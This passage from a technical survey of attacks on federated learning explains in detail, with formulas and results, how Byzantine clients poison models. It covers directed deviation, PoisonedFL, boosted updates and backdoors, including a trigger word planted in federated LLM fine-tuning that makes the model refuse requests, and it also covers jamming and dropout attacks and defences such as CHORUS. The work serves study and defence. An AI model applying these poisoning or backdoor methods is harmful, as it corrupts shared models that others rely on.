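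Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, treat the same task as a control problem. Their attack, FedSA, first obtains a deliberately mediocre reference model $\tilde{w}$, for instance by stopping training early. It then adjusts the Byzantine updates so that the gap $e = \tilde{w} - w$ between this model and the global model follows

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ke - C$$

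With $C = 0$, the gap shrinks exponentially and the global model converges to the reference model. A larger $k$ closes the gap faster but makes the change more conspicuous. If $k = 0.1$ per round, about 37% of the initial gap remains after ten rounds. With a non-zero $C$, the gap settles at $-C/k$, so the attacker can change its goal without training a new reference model.

To hold the model on this path, the attacker has to estimate how strongly the global model responds to changes in the attacker's updates. The attacker does this by comparing successive rounds, without knowing the aggregation rule. FedSA uses sliding mode control, an engineering method that adds a fixed-size correction whenever the model leaves the path. This correction compensates for moderate errors in the estimate.

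Pan and colleagues used 5 Byzantine clients out of 50 to try to lower CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 66% without an attack to chosen targets between 60% and 10%. Averaged over the aggregation rules, the final accuracy missed each target by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The largest average miss in their tests was 3.7 points, for a target of 50% on handwritten digits. In the same tests, the FMPA attack often left accuracy near its attack-free level because robust rules excluded its updates. However, these tests used half the share of attackers in the original FMPA experiments.

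The convergence theorem for FedSA is narrower than these results. It assumes that the combined update responds smoothly to the Byzantine updates and that this response is never zero. Krum can violate both conditions because it jumps from one client's update to another's and does not respond to updates it rejects. The theorem also concerns parameters rather than accuracy, so the attacker still needs test data to find the accuracy that each value of $C$ gives. The experiments nevertheless show that an attack can produce a stable training curve that levels off where the attacker wants.

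### The position of attackers in networks without a server

Some federated systems have no server. Each node acts as a client and averages its model with those of its neighbours, so changes take several rounds to spread through the network, whereas with a central server every client's update reaches the global model in one step. The damage in a system without a server therefore also depends on which nodes are Byzantine.

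Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure the influence of a set of Byzantine nodes $\mathcal{B}$ on the honest nodes $H$ over $T$ rounds by

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} (W^t)_{ij}$$

The matrix $W$ holds the weights that nodes use to average their neighbours' models, and $(W^t)_{ij}$ is the weight of node $j$'s model at node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. In a row of five nodes, where neighbours give each other a weight of 1/3, a Byzantine node in the middle has a score of 0.33 over two rounds. One at the end has a score of 0.19, because it has only one neighbour and its influence takes longer to spread.

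In their main experiments, 5 of 50 nodes were Byzantine, and the nodes trained on evenly shuffled handwritten digits for 30 rounds. The attackers added the same fixed vector to their models every round. Accuracy at honest nodes fell by 13.1 to 19.8 points across six kinds of network when the researchers placed the attackers at random, and by 20.2 to 21.3 points when the researchers chose positions that gave a high $\Phi_T$.

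The gap was widest in a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, at 13.1 against 20.8 points. The gap was about one point in a network of tightly connected groups with many links between them. Picking the nodes with the most neighbours worked well in networks with a few large hubs, but poorly where nodes were linked to others nearby. In those networks, several well-connected nodes may reach the same part of the network.

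Honest nodes in these runs used plain averaging, and the attack was large, with an added vector 64 times as long as the attacker's model at its first attack. A smaller attack over 300 rounds tested BALANCE, a rule that rejects neighbouring models too far from a node's own. Accuracy fell only slightly when the attackers held the positions used in the original BALANCE study, but the loss kept growing during training when their positions were chosen using $\Phi_T$. A defence can therefore appear robust because a test placed the attackers where they did little damage.

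### Federated language models

Organisations can also fine-tune a large language model together. Clients usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each adapted weight matrix, a client trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. LoRA adds their product $BA$, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor, to the original weights. Clients send only $A$ and $B$, which are much smaller than the full matrix.

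*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) assumes attackers who try to do as much harm as possible while keeping the product $BA$ close to that of the current global model. In the paper's formulas, the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, which weakens this limit. In an example with single numbers, four honest clients send $A = B = 1$, and one Byzantine client sends $A = 0.1$ and $B = 10$. Every client's product is 1, so a check on the products would not detect the attack. But the averages are $A = 0.82$ and $B = 2.8$, so the change to the model, which is their product, is about 2.3 instead of 1.

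The experiments fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1.2 billion, to sort texts by topic. The table shows Qwen-2.5's results under attack on questions from Yahoo! Answers, with ten possible topics. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing the same way, and HMP-GAE is the paper's proposed defence. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

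| Defence | Mean accuracy over 50 rounds | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 54.1% | 1,258 |
| FoolsGold | 60.4% | 1,549 |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 1,128 |
| HMP-GAE | 61.1% | 1,062 |

The seven-point gap between Multi-Krum and HMP-GAE shows the difference between two defences, not how much the attack lowers accuracy. Averaging accuracy over all 50 rounds also mixes the effects of slow learning and lower final accuracy.

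FoolsGold had the second-best accuracy but the worst perplexity, so a model can remain fairly good at choosing a topic while getting worse at predicting text. Classification accuracy alone could therefore understate the damage to a language model used to generate text.

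## Simulated attacks that push the model in a chosen direction

An attacker can push the model's parameters or its outputs in a chosen direction. With parameter bias, the combined update shifts the parameters the same way round after round, for example by always raising one and lowering another. With output bias, the model gives the answers the attacker wants for certain classes, groups or inputs.

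Parameter bias often appears as a general loss of accuracy. Honest training tunes a network's parameters to work together, and moving them far in an arbitrary direction disrupts this, so the model gets worse on every kind of input. The attacker controls the parameters' direction without controlling how the model then behaves. To produce output bias, the attacker trains the model towards particular answers while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. This is usually possible in a large network because many parameter settings fit the ordinary data about equally well. If the attacker changes the answers for only one input in 1,000, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

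### Pushing against honest progress

The directed-deviation attack, which Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, introduced, pushes each parameter the opposite way from honest training. In every round:

1. The attacker works out whether each parameter $j$ of the global model would rise or fall without an attack, and records $s_j = 1$ or $s_j = -1$.
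2. The attacker looks for Byzantine updates that maximise $s^\top(w - w')$, where $w$ is the global model the server would reach without the attack and $w'$ is the one it reaches with it.
3. Since the best updates depend on the aggregation rule, the attacker crafts them for the rule the server uses, or for a guess at it.

In the best attack on the trimmed mean, every Byzantine client sends a value below the smallest honest one if honest training would raise the parameter, or above the largest if honest training would lower it. The same updates work against the median, and they do not have to be extreme. In the earlier example with seven honest clients and four attackers, sending −20 lowered the trimmed mean from 1.0 to 0.53. Sending 0.15, just below the smallest honest value of 0.2, has the same effect and is much harder to notice.

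Krum selects one client's vector, so the attacker has to make it select a Byzantine one. One Byzantine client proposes the current global model, shifted by the same amount in every parameter:

$$w' = w_t - \lambda s$$

The other Byzantine clients send almost the same vector, so their vectors are close neighbours of the attacker's. With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. Nineteen of those can come from the other Byzantine clients, so the attacker's vector has to be fairly close to only 59 honest ones. The attacker starts $\lambda$ at an upper limit and halves it until Krum would choose the vector.

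An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate them from the updates the compromised clients would have sent if they were honest. The mean of those updates gives the likely direction of the honest ones. To get outside the honest range, the attacker sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

Fang and colleagues trained a small network on moderately skewed MNIST data, with 20 Byzantine clients out of 100. The table shows the share of test digits the final model got wrong.

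| Rule | No attack | Random values resembling honest ones | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The damage was greater on a harder task, classifying microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. The error with the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69%, even when the attacker saw only the clients it controlled.

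An attack that maximised the change to the model, regardless of direction, worked well against Krum but much less well against the trimmed mean and the median, for which the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

### Why consistency across rounds matters

The vector $s$ in this attack changes from round to round because it always opposes the current honest step. Late in training, honest steps are largely noise and often change sign, so the attacker's pushes also change sign and partly cancel each other out.

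Suppose an attack moves one parameter by $b$ in each of 100 rounds. If the sign is random every time, the pushes add up to about $\sqrt{100}\,b = 10b$ in one direction or the other. If the sign never changes, they add up to $100b$. In between, when the sign flips with probability $q$ from one round to the next, the typical total over $T$ rounds is about

$$b\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Over 100 rounds, this gives about $30b$ if the sign flips 10% of the time and $12b$ if it flips 40% of the time. If a defence shrinks every push to a tenth of its size, a consistent attack still moves the parameter by $10b$, as far as random pushes would move it with no defence. These estimates leave out the honest clients, whose gradients usually oppose the attack more strongly as the model gets worse.

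*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured how often signs flipped in a directed-deviation attack on the trimmed mean with MNIST. For nearly 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs flipped each round, and the model's error was high. Later the flipping rate rose above 40% and the model became accurate. A run stopped at round 1,000 would have shown severe damage, but longer training showed that much of it was a delay.

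### PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues therefore designed an attack, PoisonedFL, whose direction never changes. At the start, the attacker draws a random vector $s$ of +1s and −1s, one for each parameter. In round $t$, every Byzantine client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda^t \, (v^t \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors parameter by parameter. The vector $v^t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and it sets how hard the attack pushes each parameter relative to the others. The number $\lambda^t$ sets the overall length.

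To choose $v^t$, the attacker takes the latest change in the global model and subtracts its own previous update, scaled to the length of that change. The sizes of the entries in the result roughly estimate how honest clients spread their changes over the parameters. Copying this pattern makes the Byzantine updates look more ordinary.

The attacker sets the length $\lambda^t$ to $c$ times the length of the latest global change, starting with $c = 8$. The attacker checks whether the attack is working by looking back over 50 rounds and counting the parameters that moved in the direction given by $s$. About half would match by chance if the server had filtered out every Byzantine update. If the count is not significantly above half, the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5.

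This check is very sensitive because models have many parameters. With a million parameters, chance alone gives 500,000 matches on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so about 501,200 matches are enough to pass the test at the 1% level. The attacker needs only the global models that the server sends to every participant, not the aggregation rule or any honest update.

The main experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was Byzantine. The server selected 10% of the clients each round. The table shows the error on MNIST, where random guessing is wrong about 90% of the time. MPAF is an earlier attack that pulls the global model towards a random model.

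| Defence | No attack | Directed deviation | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.1% | 13.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 5.5% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 88.6% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 88.1% |
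| FLDetector | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90.0% |

FLAME filters out unusual updates and clips the rest. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, so it does little against attackers who deliberately keep their updates consistent. FLTrust kept accuracy at 92% on MNIST in the benchmark of 15 attacks, but here accuracy fell to 11%.

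Across five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and defence the model's accuracy fell close to that of random guessing or below it. The smallest increase, from 12% to 28%, was with the FLAME defence on a dataset of shopping records. Directed deviation did more damage than PoisonedFL in one case. With the trimmed mean on the same shopping data, the error was 70% under directed deviation and 54% under PoisonedFL. Directed deviation had a considerable advantage there because its attackers saw every honest update and knew the aggregation rule.

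The attack's success also depends on the number of attackers. With 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, PoisonedFL still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

These results are consistent with the proof that small errors can add up under rules without memory. The experiments do not test the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, because none of the eight defences combines client momentum with centered clipping. Their proof for that remedy would not cover these experiments anyway, because it allows at most 10% of clients to be Byzantine, and here one in six is.

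Xie and colleagues tested defences built specifically against PoisonedFL. One flags clients whose updates change unusually few signs between rounds. It caught the original attack, but the attackers evaded it by flipping a random 8% or so of their signs in each round and making those entries tiny. By the arithmetic above, this reduces the total push on a parameter only from $100b$ to about $92b$. Another defence shortened the model's total movement since the start of training. This lowered the error, but the error remained high because the movement still pointed in a random direction.

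### One client that boosts its update

Output bias can require very few attackers. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, a single Byzantine client among ten makes the global model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The client first trains its copy of the model to make this mistake, which gives a malicious update $\delta$. The server will multiply that update by the client's weight $\alpha$, so the client sends

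$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\delta$$

With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker sends ten times the malicious update, so the average contains that update at full strength. This is the method from Blanchard and colleagues' lemma, except that here the attacker ignores what the other clients send. The honest updates still improve the model on everything else.

After three rounds, the global model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, while its accuracy on ordinary clothing images converged to a good level. The boosted update was easy to recognise because, applied alone, it produced a model with much lower accuracy, and its entries were distributed differently from those of honest updates. The researchers then added penalties for both signs to the attacker's training, and alternated between training for the mistake and training for stealth. The resulting updates avoided detection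 in almost all rounds. The attack also succeeded when the server used Krum or the median.

### Label flipping and backdoors

In label flipping, a form of data poisoning, a client changes the labels in its data, for example by marking every 7 as a 1, and then trains normally. A few mislabelled datasets may have little effect because honest clients keep training the model on correctly labelled 7s. In the sandal experiments, label flipping by one client failed even when that client had about as many wrong labels as an honest client had examples.

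A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, labels them all with a chosen class and mixes them with normal data. The model learns to classify ordinary images correctly and to predict the chosen class whenever the patch is present. Honest clients' data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does not directly correct the mistake, although later updates may gradually overwrite it.

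### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

Studies of backdoors often give attackers favourable conditions, such as letting them choose exactly when they take part. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, mainly used random client selection. On CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients were Byzantine and the server drew ten clients per round, so about a third of rounds had no attacker. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. Training then continued without attackers for another 300.

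They report three measures. The first is the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, which excludes the earlier rounds when the backdoor was still forming. The second is the highest success rate in any round. The third is the lifespan, the number of rounds the success rate stays above 50% after the attack ends.

The table gives the average success rate over those last 30 rounds, followed by the lifespan. The fixed patch is the same in every image, A3FL optimises the patch's pattern during training, and IBA trains a second network to generate triggers.

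| Rule | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58%, 263 rounds | 97%, 299 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |
| Median | 60%, 6 rounds | 99%, 92 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 83%, 20 rounds | 100%, 292 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |
| Krum | 5%, 0 rounds | 32%, 3 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 49%, 127 rounds | 90%, 299 rounds | 100%, 299 rounds |

The fixed patch was more successful under the trimmed mean than under averaging. These attackers mixed a moderate share of poisoned images into ordinary training, so their updates did not stand out and the trimmed mean was unlikely to discard them. Krum did well against the fixed patch, but when the triggers were rare natural inputs, it allowed a 97% success rate on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting from many people.

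Rules performed very differently when all attackers took part in a single round and boosted their updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 0.8% with the trimmed mean, 0% with norm clipping and 76% with Krum. Krum gave the boosted updates good scores because they were similar to each other, even though they were unlike the honest ones. A defence can therefore appear very effective or useless depending on whether the attacker pushes hard in one round or gently over many.

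Selecting clients at random weakened some attacks. In a distributed backdoor, each attacker trains on only one piece of the trigger. The original study had the attackers take part together. Under random selection, the attack's success rate with averaging was 38% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on FEMNIST. The results of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making backdoors last longer, also depended on whether the attackers shared one dataset.

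Optimised triggers can fool even an honestly trained model, because they exploit weaknesses it already has. On CIFAR-10, they did so up to 60% of the time before any attacker had poisoned the model. The Byzantine updates therefore may not account for all of a 100% success rate during the attack.

The lifespans are also hard to compare between rules because only some rules have a server step, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1. They found that a smaller step makes a backdoor form and fade more slowly. A low success rate can also reflect a poor model. Robust learning rate, a defence that reverses the update for parameters on which clients disagree, kept the fixed patch's success rate at 0.2% on FEMNIST. But without attackers, a model trained from scratch with this defence reached only 28% accuracy, compared with 75% with averaging.

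### Blocking the clients that know a class

An attacker can also bias the outputs without sending anything. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls the network but none of the clients. Every client trains honestly, but the attacker stops some of the updates from reaching the server.

In their text experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Only 15 clients held examples of the target category, and the server picked ten clients per round. To find the clients that mattered most for this category, the attacker measured how far the model's loss on it fell after each round and credited the clients that had taken part. It then ranked clients by their average credit over several rounds. The attacker could score each client's update separately if the traffic was unencrypted.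 Otherwise, it could only compare successive global models and give every client in the round the same credit.

With unencrypted traffic, blocking the five clients with the highest scores cut accuracy on the category from 87% to 17%. With encrypted traffic, accuracy on it still fell to 22%. Overall accuracy in the unencrypted case fell from 96% to 91%. A 70-point loss on one of 14 equally common categories lowers the average by five points, so this category accounts for the whole drop.

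The attack depended on which clients the attacker blocked. In a shorter test with the same kind of data, blocking five random clients left accuracy on the target category at 54%, compared with 53% without an attack. When the attacker also controlled five poisoning clients, accuracy on that category fell to zero, although overall accuracy was still 89%.

Severi and colleagues countered the blocking by having the server run the same ranking and select the most useful clients twice as often. This raised accuracy on the category to 96%, higher than before the attack. The defense requires the server to hold examples of the category and to know in advance that the category needs protection.

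### Clients that dominate the model

Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe a "dictator" client that tries to make the global model learn only from its own data. The attack applies when the server adds up one gradient from every client in every round. The dictator keeps a private model $\hat{w}_t$, trained as if no one else existed. Writing $L_n$ for the loss of client $n$ and $m$ for the dictator, its message simplifies to

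$$M_t = \nabla L_m(\hat{w}_t) - \sum_{n \neq m} \nabla L_n(w_{t-1})$$

The dictator sends its own gradient minus the sum of what the other clients contributed in the previous round. It can calculate that sum from the change in the global model because it knows the step size and its own previous contribution. Each honest contribution therefore stays in the model for one round before the dictator removes it, and only those from the last round remain at the end of training.

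In the experiments, each of five clients held two of the ten MNIST digits. When the client with the 4s and 5s became the dictator, accuracy on its own data rose from 67% to 97% and accuracy on the other clients' data fell to zero. Average accuracy across the five clients dropped from 79% to 19%, a drop that would reveal this attack immediately, but not which client benefited. When all five clients tried to dominate at once, their corrections overshot, the loss grew rapidly and training failed to converge.

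As in the lemma about averaging, the update this attack needs tends to grow with the number of clients, and a limit on update length would restrict the attack.

### Targeted attacks on federated language models

Backdoors in language models can use words as triggers. In Dao and colleagues' tests on Reddit comments, the attackers taught a small next-word model to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". They controlled 10% of the clients and boosted those clients' updates, which the server combined by plain averaging. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, with little lasting effect on ordinary predictions. A small model for judging the sentiment of tweets was just as vulnerable.

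Larger models that follow instructions give an attacker more harmful outputs to choose from. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model refuse any request containing a secret word. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model called adapters. The network had no server, and each node averaged the adapters it received from its neighbours.

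In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2, one attacker among 16 nodes caused the worst-affected honest node to refuse up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. That node had never trained on a poisoned example. Honest nodes had absorbed part of the backdoor through averaging and passed it on in the next round. The refusal rate stayed near normal for the first twelve rounds and then rose sharply, so an early test would have missed the attack.

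Refusals are also hard to recognise as damage, because unattacked models refuse some requests too. A user who sets off the trigger by accident may think the model is just cautious.

### Whether backdoors count as Byzantine damage

Authors disagree about which of these attacks count as Byzantine, partly because the term may refer to what a client can do or to what it is trying to achieve. If it covers any client that can send arbitrary vectors, every attack by a client in this section is Byzantine. Even the blocked clients could qualify, since Yin and colleagues list unreliable communication among the causes of Byzantine behaviour.

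Other work defines "Byzantine" by the attacker's aim. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* contrasts its own attacker, who needs the model to converge, with Byzantine attackers, who want to prevent convergence or produce a bad model. Biswas and colleagues distinguish defences against Byzantine models from defences against backdoors. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri use both meanings. They treat Byzantine attacks and backdoors as separate categories, but call their "dictator" clients Byzantine even though a dictator's main aim is to preserve its own influence.

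The broad definition is more useful for describing clients, because a server cannot see what a client intends. But a Byzantine-robust rule does not necessarily protect against backdoors, because its convergence guarantees concern honest clients' data, which contains almost no images with the attacker's patch. The backdoor success rates of 60% under the median and 83% under the trimmed mean are therefore consistent with the theory. Backdoors are best treated as a separate kind of damage that a Byzantine client can cause, and they need their own tests.

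### Measures that reveal a hidden bias

The right test depends on the bias, and some tests require information that an operator may not have.

| Bias | Effect on overall accuracy | Measure that reveals it | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady push on the parameters | Usually a large drop | Length of the model's total movement, and how often each client's signs change | Past global models and each client's updates |
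| Neglect of a class or group | Small if the group is small | Accuracy for each class or group | Labelled examples from every group |
| Errors on a few chosen inputs | Almost none | The model's answers on those inputs | Knowledge of which inputs matter |
| Backdoor | Almost none | Success rate with the trigger, compared with a clean model | The trigger, or a test that works without it |

Accuracy by group is the easiest of these to add, but it is unreliable for small groups. A test set of 1,000 items spread evenly over 14 categories has about 71 per category. If accuracy in one category is 87%, the standard error is about four points, so a fall to 82% could easily be noise, though a fall to 17% would be obvious. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data would have only one example in the test set.

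A larger test set does not help detect a backdoor unless some of its inputs contain the trigger. CHORUS, the defence that Biswas and colleagues propose, tries to detect the backdoor's side effects instead. Each node gives a neighbour's adapter a few sample exchanges, including one refusal linked to an arbitrary word, and then asks a new question containing that word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal more readily than clean ones. All the nodes that received the adapter then vote on whether to reject it. In a second test, the nodes collect refusal sentences that the adapter produces and measure how much seeing an example of each sentence changes the likelihood that the adapter assigns to it. The likelihood changes less in an adapter that has memorised the sentence than in a clean one.

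In the main experiment, one test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the other missed 8%, but together they missed none. Across all the experiments, the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and nodes rejected no more than 4.7% of honest adapters. The method assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest. It checks only for refusals, so a backdoor that inserted false information or a product recommendation would need a different test.

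## Simulated attacks that delay training

Training time is the number of rounds multiplied by their average length, and an attacker can increase either. Byzantine updates that shrink, cancel or add noise to the combined step make training take more rounds. Late or missing messages can make each round longer, even if every update the server receives is honest.

### Forcing more rounds

In an invented example, 20 clients hold similar data and $f$ of them flip the sign of their updates. Each flipped update cancels one honest update, so the average keeps a fraction $s = 1 - 2f/20$ of the honest step. Suppose that a round without attackers closes 10% of the remaining distance to the best model. The number of rounds needed to close 99% of the starting distance is then

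$$T = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1 - 0.1s)}$$

| Byzantine clients out of 20 | Share of the honest step left | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44 |
| 2 | 80% | 56 |
| 4 | 60% | 75 |
| 6 | 40% | 113 |
| 8 | 20% | 228 |
| 9 | 10% | 459 |
| 10 | 0% | never |

The first two attackers add 12 rounds, while the ninth alone adds 231. The convergence bound for sign inversion in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2020) follows the same pattern. It grows with $1/(1-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the Byzantine fraction, so 20% attackers increase it by a factor of 1.7 and 40% by a factor of 5. The paper contrasts this with a milder factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is what one would expect if Byzantine clients wasted their own share of the step without cancelling anyone else's.

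If the server's operator noticed the short steps, multiplying the step size by $1/s$ would remove the delay in this noise-free example. But real updates are noisy, and flipping an update's sign doesn't reduce its noise, so larger steps amplify the noise along with the signal. When noise limits progress, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $1/s^2$, or by a factor of about 2.8 with four attackers and 25 with eight.

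Attackers can also add noise without opposing the honest step. If four of the 20 clients send pure noise five times as large as the noise in an honest client's update, the variance of the average rises 5.8-fold and the signal falls to 80% of its original size. Training then needs about $5.8/0.8^2 \approx 9$ times as many rounds when noise limits progress. Sending nothing delays training much less. If four random clients stay silent, the server averages 16 updates instead of 20 and needs at most about 25% more rounds.

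### Making each round longer

In synchronous training, the server waits for every client it selected, so the slowest one sets the length of the round. A deliberate straggler computes an honest update and sends it as late as the server allows. Suppose an ordinary round takes 30 seconds, the deadline is 120 seconds and the server draws 20 clients per round. If 5% of all clients are stragglers that reply after 119 seconds, 64% of rounds contain at least one, and the average round takes 87 seconds. Even 1% of clients would lengthen the average round by about half. Robust aggregation doesn't help, because the updates are honest.

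*FedLesScan* (2022), a study of slow clients in federated systems that run on rented cloud functions, notes that malicious clients could straggle on purpose but have more powerful options, such as poisoning. Those options are more powerful for damaging accuracy, but for delaying training, straggling has the advantage of leaving no trace in the update. The experiments simulate clients that crash or miss the end of the round, regardless of intent, and do not model an attacker who chooses when to be late.

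An outsider can cause the same delay by jamming, which is transmitting radio interference to stop messages from arriving. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) built a 5G test network with three clients. The base station's scheduling messages are unencrypted, and their timing reveals when a client downloads the model, computes and uploads. A listener could usually tell from these messages alone which family of neural network the clients were training.

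Jamming one client's link lengthened a synchronous round from 44 to 243 seconds for a convolutional network (common in image recognition) and from 26 to 195 seconds for a recurrent network (which processes sequences). Total training time rose proportionally much less, by 152% for the convolutional network and 157% for the recurrent one, perhaps because the jammer disrupted only some of the rounds.

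### Dropped and silenced clients

When the server doesn't wait for a missing update, training isn't delayed, but the model loses the information in that update. In *DROPFL*, a poster at a 2024 signal-processing conference, Qian, Shen and colleagues tested three attacks that exploit this. Their attacker controls the upload channel of some compromised clients and can block their updates but not alter them. In persistent dropout, the attacker blocks every update from these clients. In random dropout, it blocks a random selection of their updates each round, which is harder to notice. The third attack estimates each compromised client's Shapley value, a measure of how much its update adds to the model on average, then blocks the most valuable updates.

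In tests on MNIST with different numbers of clients, training took more rounds to reach 90% test accuracy under both random and Shapley-based dropout than without an attack. Accuracy losses elsewhere were modest. In one test with skewed data, Shapley-based dropout lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. However, training under dropout did not converge on the most skewed versions of two harder image datasets.

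Random dropout adds little noise because it removes few updates. If the attacker holds 20% of clients and drops half of them each round, the round loses about 10% of its updates, and the noise variance in the average rises by only 11%. Dropping carefully chosen clients has a larger effect, especially when no other client has similar data.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, analysed the worst case. In every round, the server samples clients at random, and an adversary who knows all the data and everything that has happened so far silences up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. With $G$ measuring data heterogeneity and $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise, no algorithm can guarantee an expected squared gradient norm below

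$$\frac{\epsilon(G^2 + \sigma^2)}{8}$$

The floor comes from biased selection. Suppose that at the best model five clients have a gradient of +1 and five have −1. Silencing one of the +1 clients in every round leaves a sum of −1, so the model moves away from that point until the remaining clients' gradients cancel out. The floor persists even if all clients hold similar data ($G = 0$), because the adversary can silence whichever clients' noise happens to help training.

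Simple variants of FedAvg come within a constant factor of this floor and do not require knowing $\epsilon$. The proof first assumes that $\sqrt{\epsilon}B$ is at most 0.1. Since the heterogeneity parameter $B$ is at least 1, at most 1% of clients can be silenced under this assumption. The result extends to larger fractions, but with worse constants.

The part of their error bound that shrinks with more rounds does not contain $\epsilon$, so in theory silence raises the error floor without changing the speed of convergence. A higher floor can still delay when a run reaches a fixed target, so the extra rounds needed to reach 90% accuracy in the DropFL experiment are compatible with the theorem. For example, if the error after $T$ rounds is $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus the floor and the target is 0.1, training takes 100 rounds with no floor, 400 with a floor of 0.05 and 10,000 with a floor of 0.09.

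### Jamming in networks with and without a server

In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023) measured how jamming affects the number of training rounds. In their main simulation, 20 radio sensors learned to distinguish two types of signal, averaging their models with those of their neighbours. The attacker controlled no sensors but could jam about a quarter of the links. It either chose links at random or used targeted jamming, which started with the minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose loss splits the network.

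They declared convergence once the best average accuracy so far had practically stopped rising for 100 rounds. Runs ended after 1,000 rounds.

| Jamming | Rounds to convergence | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Random links | 641 | 94.8% | 54.7% |
| Targeted links | 571 | 89.7% | 54.7% |
| Random links near two jammers | 842 | 93.0% | 87.5% |
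| Targeted links near two jammers | at least 1,000 | 76.8% | 51.1% |
| All links | at least 1,000 | 72.0% | 50.0% |

Random jamming with unlimited range mostly delayed training. It increased the number of rounds by 29% and barely reduced average accuracy, although the worst sensor did little better than guessing. Random jamming near two fixed jammers increased the number of rounds by 69% and reduced average accuracy by two points.

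Training converged in 571 rounds under targeted jamming with unlimited range and in 641 under random jamming, but the comparison is misleading because the targeted run stopped improving at a lower accuracy. An attack that does more lasting damage can reduce the number of rounds to convergence. Counting rounds to a fixed accuracy instead would show that the targeted run reached that accuracy late or never.

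The earlier *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) used a similar task with a server and ten clients. After 100 rounds without an attack, accuracy was 94.4%. Blocking one client's uploads reduced it to 84.8% at worst. Blocking the server's messages to one client reduced it to 63.1%, because that client kept training its old model and sending the result to be averaged with the others. Attacks usually did the most damage when they blocked uploads from a client with poor local accuracy, whose data the others lacked, or downloads to a client with good local accuracy.

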